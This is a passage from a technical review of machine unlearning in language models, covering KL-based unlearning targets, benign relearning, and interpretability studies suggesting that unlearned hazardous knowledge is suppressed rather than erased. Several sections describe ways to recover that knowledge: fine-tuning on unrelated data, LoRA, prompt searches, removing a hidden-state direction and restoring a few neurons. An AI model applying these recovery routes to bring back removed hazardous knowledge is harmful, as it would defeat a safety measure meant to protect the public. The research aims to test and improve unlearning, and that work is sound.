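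KL-based methods vary in how well they withstand fine-tuning. Models unlearned with MaxEnt quickly recovered the forgotten knowledge, as did those unlearned with gradient difference in the same experiment. Models unlearned with JensUn recovered much less than those unlearned with gradient difference after 200 unlearning steps each, and less than those unlearned with NPO after 2,000 each. ELM looks better than RMU, but across separate tests that are hard to compare. What a method trains the model to output, and for how long, seems to matter more than whether it uses KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the model's output and the target.

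JensUn and IDK-AP both train the model towards a refusal, and models unlearned with either method recovered little of the targeted knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated data. This is a little surprising, since refusal seems the shallowest kind of forgetting, in which the model only has to learn to say something different. However, fine-tuning on mathematics, for example, doesn't train a model to answer questions about viruses, so it may leave a refusal on that subject in place. Low recovery from unrelated data is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

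### Why harmless data can undo unlearning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can restore forgotten material, which researchers call "benign relearning". This worries developers even when there is no attacker, because customers routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known example in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, which did not contain the passage, and the model reproduced the passage.

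The natural explanation is that the descriptions share a topic with the passage. BLUR, a later benchmark from the same group, seemed to confirm this, because the model recovered more when the fine-tuning text was closer in topic to the forgotten subject. For each subject, BLUR offers closely related, loosely related and unrelated text. For Harry Potter, these are passages about Harry himself, passages about wizards and magic in general, and "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless pseudo-Latin filler.

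Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in that comparison. BLUR trains for one pass over each text, and the closely related collections are often larger, so the models received more training steps on them. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For Harry Potter, fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum" recovered about as much as fine-tuning on passages about Harry.

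This comparison used models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, with and without a KL term on the retain set. The fine-tuning was very light, at 9 steps for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU. The score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the rise may come from recovering the original model's style rather than its facts.

### Shared topic or shared syntax

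Yoon and colleagues then tested their own explanation, that recovery depends on syntax. By this they mean the surface pattern of the sentences. They measure it by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

The experiment used a Llama-2-7B chat model that had been trained on all 200 TOFU authors and then made to unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave details such as place and date of birth (for example, Kuwait City, 1956) and asked for the author's full name. One fine-tuning set contained all the remaining questions about the same ten authors. The second set asked for full names in the same form, but of authors the model was supposed to remember. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45, against 0.23), although the only topic they shared was authors.

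Fine-tuning on the second set restored far more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the wrong authors restored names within a few updates, while training on questions about the right authors (the first set) restored none. This is surprising because the first set contains the missing names. One of its entries states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is most of the answer to the test question above.

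Yoon and colleagues included a control that most relearning tests lack. They gave the same fine-tuning to a model trained without the ten authors, and it produced no names from either set at any point up to 47 steps. The names that came back in the unlearned models must therefore have been in their weights. Ten authors are too few to measure recovery rates precisely, but they are enough to distinguish rapid recovery from none.

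One of the three unlearning methods in this experiment, SCRUB, uses KL divergence. It pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SCRUB suppressed the names much sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but it was also the most vulnerable to fine-tuning: training on questions about other authors restored the forgotten names completely. This is evidence against maximising KL divergence from the original model, which gives the model no target distribution that excludes the concept. It is weaker evidence about methods such as ELM, which do provide one.

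### How syntax brings facts back

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template and a keyword. In "The author's full name is Hina Ameen", the first five words are the template and the name is the keyword. They compared the average prediction loss on the two parts:

loss ratio = loss on template tokens / loss on keyword tokens

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Because the forget set repeats the same phrases across questions, training suppresses the phrases more than the names. The model stops giving the name largely because it can no longer start the sentence.

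Some invented figures show how well this can hide a fact. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each of the five template words to 0.01 and leaves each of the two names at 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is then about 3 in 100 billion, and the fact would appear to be gone in a test. Fine-tuning on other authors' names then brings each template word back to 0.9. The model learns nothing about Hina Ameen from this, but the probability of the full answer rises to about 15%.

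If this explanation is right, more varied forget-set text should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in varied ways, which reduced their similarity to the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. With this text, the loss ratio settled near 1, and no names came back after 50 steps of gradient ascent. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it was damaged less. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, up from 0.16 with the original wording, though both scores are poor.

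Singh and colleagues used five rephrasings of each question in the unlearning runs above. The rephrasings may have helped JensUn, but they can't explain its advantage over gradient difference and NPO, which trained on the same ones. The relearning results are compatible with either explanation of benign relearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set recovered more of the forgotten facts than fine-tuning on the general questions did, but the retain set is closer to those facts in both topic and wording, since its questions were requested in a similar style.

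If the syntax explanation is right, the KL targets most vulnerable to fine-tuning should be those that suppress sentence templates as well as facts. UNDIAL also lowers the probability of ordinary words such as "the" and "is", so it should suppress templates much as gradient ascent does. Dong and colleagues' variant that trains only on nouns or names should do better. An oracle would do best, because it can produce "The author's full name is" and lacks only the name. A model that matched it would have no suppressed template for fine-tuning to restore.

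Yet the student that matched an oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiment still relearned Korean quickly. The recovery of suppressed templates therefore can't be the only way forgotten material comes back, and better wording in the forget set would not by itself turn suppression into erasure. Yoon and colleagues explain well why fine-tuning on harmless data recovers short, formulaic facts, but whole languages and skills may return through a different mechanism.

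They also report that LoRA, a popular technique that saves compute by training only small add-on matrices, restored the names faster than fine-tuning all the weights. An attacker would then need less compute to recover them. But the experiments used a learning rate fifty times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for the full model (0.000002). Although LoRA usually needs a higher rate, the gap makes it hard to say how much of the faster recovery is due to the technique.

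### Recovery without fine-tuning

Some models reveal the material they were meant to forget without any fine-tuning. In a controlled Microsoft Research study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten when changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* shows how wide this gap can be, reporting extraction rates only slightly lower than without unlearning. Resistance to prompts also does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, an automated search for prompts broke the original model within 200 steps and failed against ELM after more than 5,000, but fine-tuning still recovered a third of ELM's lost accuracy in biology.

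## What changes inside a language model after unlearning?

Most of the unlearned models that researchers have looked inside still contain much of the targeted knowledge, but something keeps them from using it. Some models contain extra activity that disrupts the computation of an answer. Others seem to compute the answer and then suppress it in their last layers. But most of this work concerns methods without a KL target. ELM and UNDIAL are the main exceptions, and the evidence on both is mixed.

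### How to look inside

A language model processes text in layers (Llama-2-7B has 32). For each token, the model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it, and the final hidden state determines the logits. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which adds associations, including much of what the model has learned about the world.

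The feed-forward block consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the hidden state. When a neuron fires, it adds its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the hidden state, multiplied by how strongly it fires. On the wizard prompt, a neuron might respond to "wizard" and "first year" together and have an output vector that raises the logit of "Hogwarts". Unlearning could stop the model from producing the word by changing that output vector, by keeping the neuron from firing, by preventing attention from passing on the word "wizard", or by making a later layer cancel the neuron's contribution.

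Some tools for telling suppression from erasure, such as probes, only observe the model. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no trained classifier. It applies the model's final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Similarity measures compare the activations of two models over many texts.

Other tools intervene on a model's activations or weights and measure how its answer changes. Activation patching copies hidden states or neuron activations from one model's run into another's. Parameter restoration resets only selected weights to their values from before unlearning. If the answer returns, the restored part must have been involved in its disappearance.

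### Stored knowledge or its retrieval?

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of intervention in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* to test whether unlearning changes what a model stores or how it retrieves it. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They used gradient difference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Neither method has a KL target on the forget set.

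They then restored one ingredient at a time, in windows of five neighbouring layers: the neurons' output vectors, the strengths with which the neurons fire, or the results of attention. They measured success by how far the logits moved back towards the original model's:

recovery score = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference between the two models' logits over the next 30 tokens. If restoration reduced the error from 5 to 1, the score would be 0.8.

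Restoring the output vectors had almost no effect, with the score staying below 0.001 in every layer of both models. Restoring attention raised it above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other. Restoring the firing strengths in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring attention and firing strengths together raised it to a peak above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge intact and changes how the model retrieves it.

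The experiment shows convincingly that these methods did not work by damaging the output vectors, but it is less clear that the knowledge was intact. The restored firing strengths came from the original model's run on the same question, and in the last layers they do much to determine the next word, so patching them in may supply the answer instead of uncovering it. Also, a vector that promotes "Hogwarts" does not by itself store the fact that young wizards go there. That fact depends on the link between the vector and the pattern that makes the neuron fire, so a method that changed the pattern would have changed some of the stored knowledge too.

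The only KL-based method, NPO with a KL term, appears in a separate test of the models' answers. It uses KL to protect the model's other knowledge. As this and three other methods reduced the word overlap with the original answers on the target concepts, they also reduced it on unrelated questions. Hong and colleagues attribute these side effects to changes in the last layers, which every answer has to pass through.

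### Noise and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in November 2026. They used unlearned models to test whether individual neurons are useful for safety work, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

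Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The models' accuracy had fallen towards chance on the standard test, which looks at the letter the model chooses. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

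The count of 14 would be easier to interpret next to the result for a control model never trained on the material, because some wrong options are obviously implausible. The count also doesn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

Neuron activity shows two patterns. In the models that do best on the standard test, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but still fire weakly on other text. The stronger firing adds noise that disrupts the computation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off.

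Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) or TAR (a method designed to resist fine-tuning) instead appear to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times with TAR. That explains why the damage in these models extends to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

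Interventions on neurons support the idea that unlearning blocked the knowledge rather than erasing it. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In some models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made suppressed correct answers rank first again, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Those few dozen neurons more likely blocked the answers than stored them. They are unlikely to have stored so many, because in the companion study on how models store facts, removing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

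In models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the hidden states on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the headline count, the K-FADE and CUT models were below half before the direction was removed, so they were not among the 14. The count would then understate how many of the 23 models retained the knowledge.

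A mismatch between training texts and test questions could explain why the best-scoring methods produce noise. WMDP methods train on a set of texts, but many of the test questions ask about facts those texts don't contain. A method that removed only what it had trained on would leave many of the answers untouched and score badly. To score well, a method has to affect the whole subject, and an easy way to do that is to recognise cybersecurity text and disrupt whatever follows. Infobae reports that the researchers think a method that really deleted the information might not do well on today's tests.

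Some neurons respond to more than one subject, which makes precise deletion even harder. The companion study found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Removing the neuron to make the model forget the tool could also affect the model's knowledge of the Bible.

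When the researchers instead disabled the neurons that support a chosen fact, the result looked more like ignorance. According to 新智元, the model answered Borges rather than García Márquez when asked who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Someone who knew only that a famous Latin American writer wrote the novel might make the same mistake.

None of the methods named here is one of the KL-target methods described earlier, so the study is not direct evidence about KL targets. But a KL target does not prevent a model from learning a similar shortcut, and Lee and colleagues suspected that MaxEnt had taught one on WMDP.

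In earlier work on RMU, removing a single direction from the model's hidden states restored much but not all of the hazardous knowledge. The post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* therefore distinguishes a shallow effect, in which junk floods the hidden state, from a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) also trace hidden knowledge to neurons, arguing that common methods create "spurious unlearning neurons" that conceal the knowledge without erasing it.

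### Can the model use what a probe can read?

Even if a probe can read an answer from a model's hidden states, the model may be unable to use that answer. The probe is a separately trained classifier, and it may pick out a faint pattern that no later layer responds to. It may also learn part of the task itself. On a four-choice question, for example, the hidden state contains information about the wording of all four options, and without a control, a probe could score well by learning which kinds of wording tend to be correct.

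A linear probe can fail even when the information remains in the model, because it reads only information that lies along a fixed direction. Unlearning can rearrange the hidden states so that the information no longer lies along that direction.

This makes the internal evidence on ELM hard to interpret. ELM is one of the few methods with a KL target whose internal effects have been studied. Gandikota and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of their unlearned models and found accuracy close to chance in all layers. They also measured the overall size of the activations on hazardous text. In ELM models, it was altered in the early layers but returned to normal in the middle layers, whereas in RMU models it stayed abnormal throughout. ELM therefore does not seem to fill the later layers with noise as RMU does, which fits with its more fluent output.

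The probe result is not strong evidence of erasure, because probes also scored near chance on RMU, which fine-tuning easily reverses. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), an outside evaluation of eight methods, combined prompts, logits and probes and concluded that ELM's removal was superficial.

### Letting the original model read the hidden states

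Activation patching can avoid the problem with probes because it tests whether the original model's own layers can use the information, instead of training a new classifier. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) applied this idea in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, where they developed the Unlearning Depth Score on TOFU's invented authors.

The test needs three versions of the same model: the original, the unlearned model, and a model that never trained on the forgotten authors, which serves as the oracle. The original reads a question and the start of an answer. At the point where the missing fact comes next, the researcher replaces its hidden state in one layer with that of the oracle. The original then has to finish the computation from a state that lacks the fact, and the log-probability of the correct answer falls. The researcher repeats this with the unlearned model's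 hidden state and compares the two falls:

erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's state / fall with the oracle's state

The ratio is 1 if the unlearned model's state contains as little about the fact as the oracle's, and 0 if putting that state into the original model does not change its prediction. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The final score averages the ratio over the layers, giving more weight to those where the oracle's state causes a bigger fall and leaving out those where that fall is 0.05 nats or less.

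In one example, the answer is "historical fiction", but the unlearned model has learned to prefer "I don't know". Patching the oracle's layer 13 state into the original model lowers the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while patching in the unlearned model's state lowers it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. Patching therefore measures erasure at this layer as 0.23, but the logit lens shows full erasure. Over all layers, erasure is 0.21 by patching and 0.80 by the logit lens. Unlearning probably changed the hidden state so that the model's final step could no longer decode the answer directly, although the original model's remaining layers could still recover it.

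Unlike a probe, patching shows that the information is in a form the original model can use. But the unlearned model's own later layers may no longer be able to use it, and fine-tuning might have to repair them first.

The depth score gives sensible results when the right answer is known. Models that had trained on half of the forgotten authors scored between 0.46 and 0.50. Lee, Kim and Jo also tried to separate 30 models that had trained on the forgotten authors from 30 that had not. The depth score reached 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

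They then applied it to eight unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows five of them, each at the setting with the best overall score. The last column comes from membership tests, which check a model's probabilities for signs that it was trained on a given text. A score of 1 means these tests work as well on the unlearned model as on the oracle, and 0 means the results are very different.

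| Method | Internal erasure | Agreement with the oracle on membership tests |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.251 | 0.000 |

UNDIAL has the highest internal erasure score of the eight methods. The score is above 0.77, the boundary that best separated models with the facts from models without them. This appears to be the best internal evidence that a KL target can erase something.

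The other scores are evidence against that reading. UNDIAL's overall score was only 0.088, the harmonic mean of its scores for forgetting as measured by the outputs, agreement on the membership tests, and general usefulness. The membership score is 0.091, so at least one of the other two must be below 0.09. Either the model still reproduced the answers, which would contradict the internal score, or it had become nearly useless. The depth score cannot distinguish a damaged hidden state from one that lacks only the forgotten fact, because either one makes the original model fail and the ratio is capped at 1. Lee, Kim and Jo warn about this and recommend checking general ability alongside the depth score.

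Even without that problem, the result might not apply to knowledge from pretraining, which seems harder to remove than facts added by fine-tuning, such as those in TOFU.

The bottom row of the table is also relevant to KL targets, because ordinary training on a fixed refusal amounts to minimising forward KL. This training erased very little internally. In one model, the score reached 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 for names, book titles and other facts. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes", so learning to say it changes how the model handles the fact, while for a person's name it only changes the output. JensUn, which also trains towards a refusal but for far longer, may erase more internally, but these results are a reason to check whether it does.

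### Reversible and irreversible change

The size of the internal change may also help distinguish suppression from erasure. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares models before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. It classifies forgetting as "catastrophic" if performance on retained material also collapses, and as "reversible" if brief fine-tuning almost restores the original performance. The goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

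Researchers have used several measures of internal change. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Comparing these before and after unlearning shows whether the directions have rotated or the activations have moved along them. Centred kernel alignment measures how similarly two models arrange the same texts relative to one another, even if the individual activation values differ. Fisher information measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

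A single round of unlearning was mostly reversible in Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model trained to forget material such as scientific abstracts and computer code. One method, gradient ascent with a KL term on the retain set, reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set restored accuracy to about 77%, and the internal representations had remained largely intact. Accuracy recovered similarly after unlearning with random labels. Some of this recovery could be new learning, since the comparison is with the original model and not with one never trained on the forget set.

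Repeated unlearning did more damage. With up to 100 requests in a row, performance sometimes collapsed on everything and then returned after relearning. In these cases, fine-tuning restored the knowledge, but jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt did not. With stronger settings, fine-tuning also failed to repair the model. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the weights change. A small change near the output can ruin the answers while the earlier layers still work, but widespread changes across the layers can destroy what the model needs to recover. They found one case that looked both targeted and irreversible, which they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

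Similarity measures are a poor test of what a model knows. In Lee, Kim and Jo's comparison, centred kernel alignment scored 0.648 at separating models that had trained on the forgotten authors from models that had not, and Fisher information scored 0.712. Both did better than chance but much worse than patching. A model can reorganise its activations and still keep a fact, or lose a fact with little overall change. These measures are better for estimating how much of a network unlearning has disturbed.

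Two of the six methods in the main experiments include a KL term, and both compute it on the retain set. UNDIAL appears in a supplementary comparison with three other methods.

### Where KL targets remain unexamined

These studies did not examine the internals of models unlearned with MaxEnt, Unilogit, Divergence Decoding or JensUn. They also did not examine those of the student that matched an oracle's outputs almost exactly and then quickly relearned Korean, which is the most informative case.

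Activation patching could be used on that student, although the oracle could not supply the baseline. Lee and colleagues trained their oracle from scratch, so its hidden states encode information differently from the original's. Copying them into the original would break its predictions whether or not the states contained any Korean. The TOFU models avoid this problem because they all come from the same pretrained model. The student could still be tested because it started as the original and the test can run without a baseline. When Lee, Kim and Jo left the oracle out, the ranking of 150 unlearned models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.994).

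A researcher could copy the student's hidden states on Korean sentences into the original model, one layer at a time. If the original still predicted good Korean from the student's middle layers, the student would be processing the language much as before and suppressing it near the output. A failure could mean that the student no longer processes Korean in those layers, or that its long training changed how it encodes everything. Running the same test on English could check for the second possibility.

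## Why can matched outputs leave the concept in the weights?

A KL objective changes a model's weights only while its outputs differ from the reference model's. Once they match, the training signal disappears, and any part of the network that computes the concept without affecting the outputs stays as it was. Fine-tuning can then put that part back into use in fewer steps than building it from scratch would take. Very small networks can behave this way. In large language models, this is the most plausible reason why a student that matched an oracle still relearned Korean quickly, but nobody has confirmed this in large models, and researchers have proposed other explanations for why unlearning is so easy to reverse.

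### The training signal ends when the outputs match

The gradient of forward KL follows from the way a model turns its logits z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Training can change only the cross-entropy with the reference's probabilities p, which is −Σ pⱼ ln qⱼ. Raising the logit of token i slightly changes ln qᵢ at a rate of 1 − qᵢ, and changes the logarithm for every other token at a rate of −qᵢ. The other tokens have a total reference probability of 1 − pᵢ, so the gradient is

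−pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)qᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

For the wizard prompt, with the oracle as the reference, these are the earlier values of 0.88 for "Hogwarts", −0.54 for "school" and −0.34 for "college".

The weights receive this signal through the logits. For any weight in any layer,

gradient for the weight = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × (effect of the weight on logit i)

added up over all tokens and positions. When the model matches the reference everywhere, every difference qᵢ − pᵢ is zero, and so is the gradient for every weight. This is true even if a middle layer still works out that the young wizard is going to Hogwarts and a later layer cancels the result. Reverse KL has the same property, since its gradient is also zero at a perfect match.

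The second factor in the formula can be zero even while the outputs still differ. If a later layer blocks a weight's contribution, that weight has no effect on the logits and gets no correction. The signal for rare tokens also becomes small before the outputs match. For a Korean token with a probability of 0.0001 under the oracle and 0.001 under the student, the signal is only 0.0009.

Many training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step regardless of the outputs. Over enough steps, this could erase a concept that the KL gradient no longer affects.

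### A model with two weights

The smallest network that can hide a concept has one input x and two weights, and its output is w2 × w1 × x. One can think of w1 as recognising the concept and w2 as passing the result on to the output. Suppose the concept is present when x = 1 leads to an output of 1. Relearning it means reducing half the squared error, ½(output − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, each step changes the weights as follows:

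new w1 = w1 + 0.1 × (1 − output) × w2
new w2 = w2 + 0.1 × (1 − output) × w1

A suppressed model has w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. It still detects the concept but passes no signal to the output. A nearly untrained model has w1 = 0.01 and w2 = 0. Both models output 0 for every possible x, so prompting could not distinguish them.

| Step | Suppressed: w1 | w2 | Output | Nearly untrained: w1 | w2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
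| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.00000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 1.009 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.0101 | 0.0020 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 1.024 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.0103 | 0.0030 | 0.00003 |
| 6 | 1.089 | 0.472 | 0.514 | 0.0115 | 0.0062 | 0.00007 |

The suppressed model's output passes 0.5 at step 6, compared with step 56 for the nearly untrained model. The correction to w2 is proportional to w1, so at the start it is a hundred times larger in the suppressed model.

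Unlearning can produce the suppressed model even when no one intends it to. An original model with w1 = 1.27 and w2 = 0.79 has an output of 1. Training it towards an output of 0 with the same step size brings it to about w1 = 0.98 and w2 = 0. Any setting in which either weight is zero would have satisfied the objective, including w1 = w2 = 0, where the concept is gone. Training stopped at a solution close to the starting weights, about 0.84 away. The nearest solution was 0.79 away, and w1 = w2 = 0 was 1.5 away.

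However, this depends on the starting weights. If both weights start at 1, they shrink together. After 100 steps of unlearning, each is about 0.22 and the output is 0.05. Relearning then takes 16 steps, and would take longer if the unlearning had gone further. The toy model therefore shows that matched outputs can leave a concept in the weights, not that they always do.

Training also tends to stop near the starting weights in larger models. In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) study models with more weights than data points, which can usually fit the data perfectly with infinitely many different settings of the weights. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. For nonlinear models, they prove that it ends at one almost as close if small changes to the weights affect the outputs in a sufficiently regular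 way around the starting point.

The theorem does not cover the oracle-matching experiment, because the students in the language setting had far more values to fit than weights. They had to match the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each of about 2 billion positions. The theorem also mainly concerns squared error. It makes it plausible, but does not show, that a language model stays near its starting weights.

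If many models fit the same outputs, a definition of unlearning must specify which one is wanted. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that a model which fits all its training data perfectly also fits the retain set perfectly, so fitting the retain set isn't enough to define unlearning. They propose choosing the simplest model that fits, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the toy model, that rule selects w1 = w2 = 0. Their setting has no KL target on the forget set, but the same reasoning applies to one, because adding a preference for small weights pushes training to change w1 even when matching the outputs doesn't require it.

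### Reading the concept in a small network

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues check the weights directly in slightly larger networks. These two-layer networks receive a list of true and false values and judge whether they satisfy a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause stands for a concept. In a trained network, some neurons have large weights on exactly the variables of one clause, so the weights show which clauses the network has learned.

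Three methods were used to remove a clause from the network. Gradient ascent trained the network against the clause. The task-vector method fine-tuned a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the weight change from the original. Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on examples that did not involve the clause. Each method was set so that the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others, and the resulting networks were then fine-tuned for up to 60 epochs.

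The table gives the median number of epochs until the network again recognised 80% of the examples that satisfy the removed clause. The last column shows how much the weights on the clauses differ in direction from those of the original network, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no resemblance).

| Method | Fine-tuned on the removed clause | On all clauses | On other clauses only | Difference from the original weights |
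|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never) | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never) | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never | 0.99–1.01 |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method each hid the clause with a tiny change. The clause was still plainly visible in the weights, and fine-tuning on other clauses could bring it back.

The distillation row is weaker evidence of erasure than it appears. That network started from random weights, and any two networks trained from different random weights would probably differ about as much. It corresponds to the fresh student in the oracle-matching experiment, so it is little guide to what happens when a developer trains the original model to match a reference. Kodama and colleagues also had no network that had never learned the clause, so 17 epochs could be the normal time it takes to learn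 one. The 80% criterion ignores false alarms, so a network can meet it by answering yes more often to everything. This may be why the distilled networks passed when they saw only examples of the removed clause.

To find out how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights with the direction back to the original network. After task-vector unlearning, on average 97% to 100% of the movement in the removed clause's weights was in the direction of the original network. After gradient ascent, it was 85% to 100%. Random movement would give about 42% for a clause of four variables and 29% for one of eight, so they conclude that recovery retraces the path of the erasure.

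However, some of this agreement may arise simply because the variables of a clause all play the same role. Unlearning should therefore lower their weights by similar amounts, and learning should raise them by similar amounts. Two such changes lie along the same line even if they are unrelated. The tiny distances are better evidence that the clause had survived.

None of this transfers directly to a large language model. These networks have two layers and learn at most eight clauses, and the researchers wrote the concepts themselves. A language model spreads a concept over many layers and uses the same neurons for unrelated things. Also, none of the three methods trained the original network to match an oracle.

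### How far the weights move

If recovery is easy because unlearning barely changes the weights, changing them more should prevent it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers that were supposed to forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. A model retrained without the photographs recognised a little under half of them, and fine-tuning it on the retain set, which contained none of them, hardly changed that. Several unlearned models started at a similar level but recognised nearly all of the photographs after the same fine-tuning.

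Two of the most vulnerable methods are related to KL objectives. SCRUB maximises the divergence on the forget set. Random relabelling gives each forgotten image a new random label at every step, which Siddiqui and colleagues compare to minimising the divergence from a uniform distribution, so it is similar to MaxEnt. Both methods moved the weights only a short distance from their original values. Methods that moved them further, including two that penalise large weights, were generally less vulnerable.

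They then used two new methods to increase the distance on purpose. One added random noise to every weight, then repaired the model by training on the retain set. The other rewarded distance directly. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods, though the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

Distance from the original model can't be the whole explanation. In the two-weight model, raising w1 from 1 to 3 while keeping w2 at 0 increases that distance and leaves the output at 0, but the model then relearns faster, reaching an output of 0.9 in a single step. Noise probably works because it damages whatever holds the concept, along with much else.

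Evidence from language models supports this. Across 30 checkpoints of Llama models that had unlearned TOFU authors, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance and recovery. Without the checkpoints from their own pruning method, the correlation weakened to −0.10, and for the larger of the two models it changed sign. Their pruning method sets weights to zero if they matter much more for forget-set text than for retain-set text. An older pruning method moved the larger model further (192 against 162 on their scale), but more of the unlearned material came back after fine-tuning on both sets. Extraction strength rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with the older method and from 0.09 to 0.20 with theirs, which slightly reduced general usefulness.

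Their reasoning matches the toy model, where the correction to w2 was proportional to w1. Fine-tuning corrects a weight in proportion to the activation that reaches it, so fine-tuning on ordinary text can't restore weights whose inputs that text never activates. They add that this protection weakens when the attacker also has forget-set text, which activates those inputs.

Rounding a language model's weights to fewer bits can also bring back unlearned knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to unlearning changing the weights so little that rounding cancels the changes. However, 4-bit rounding restored nothing in a Yi-6B model that Xu and colleagues had put through 100 rounds of unlearning.

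### Sharp regions of the loss surface

Another explanation is that an unlearned model may sit on a narrow peak of the loss surface, which gives a model's prediction loss at every possible setting of its weights. At such a peak, the loss on the forgotten text is high but falls steeply in some nearby direction. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) plotted this surface for a model unlearned with NPO in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* and found it sharp.

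They flattened it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the weights that would do most to undo the unlearning, and then trains the model so that it would still have forgotten after that change. To a good approximation, this adds a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss:

loss with SAM ≈ forget loss + ρ × (size of its gradient)

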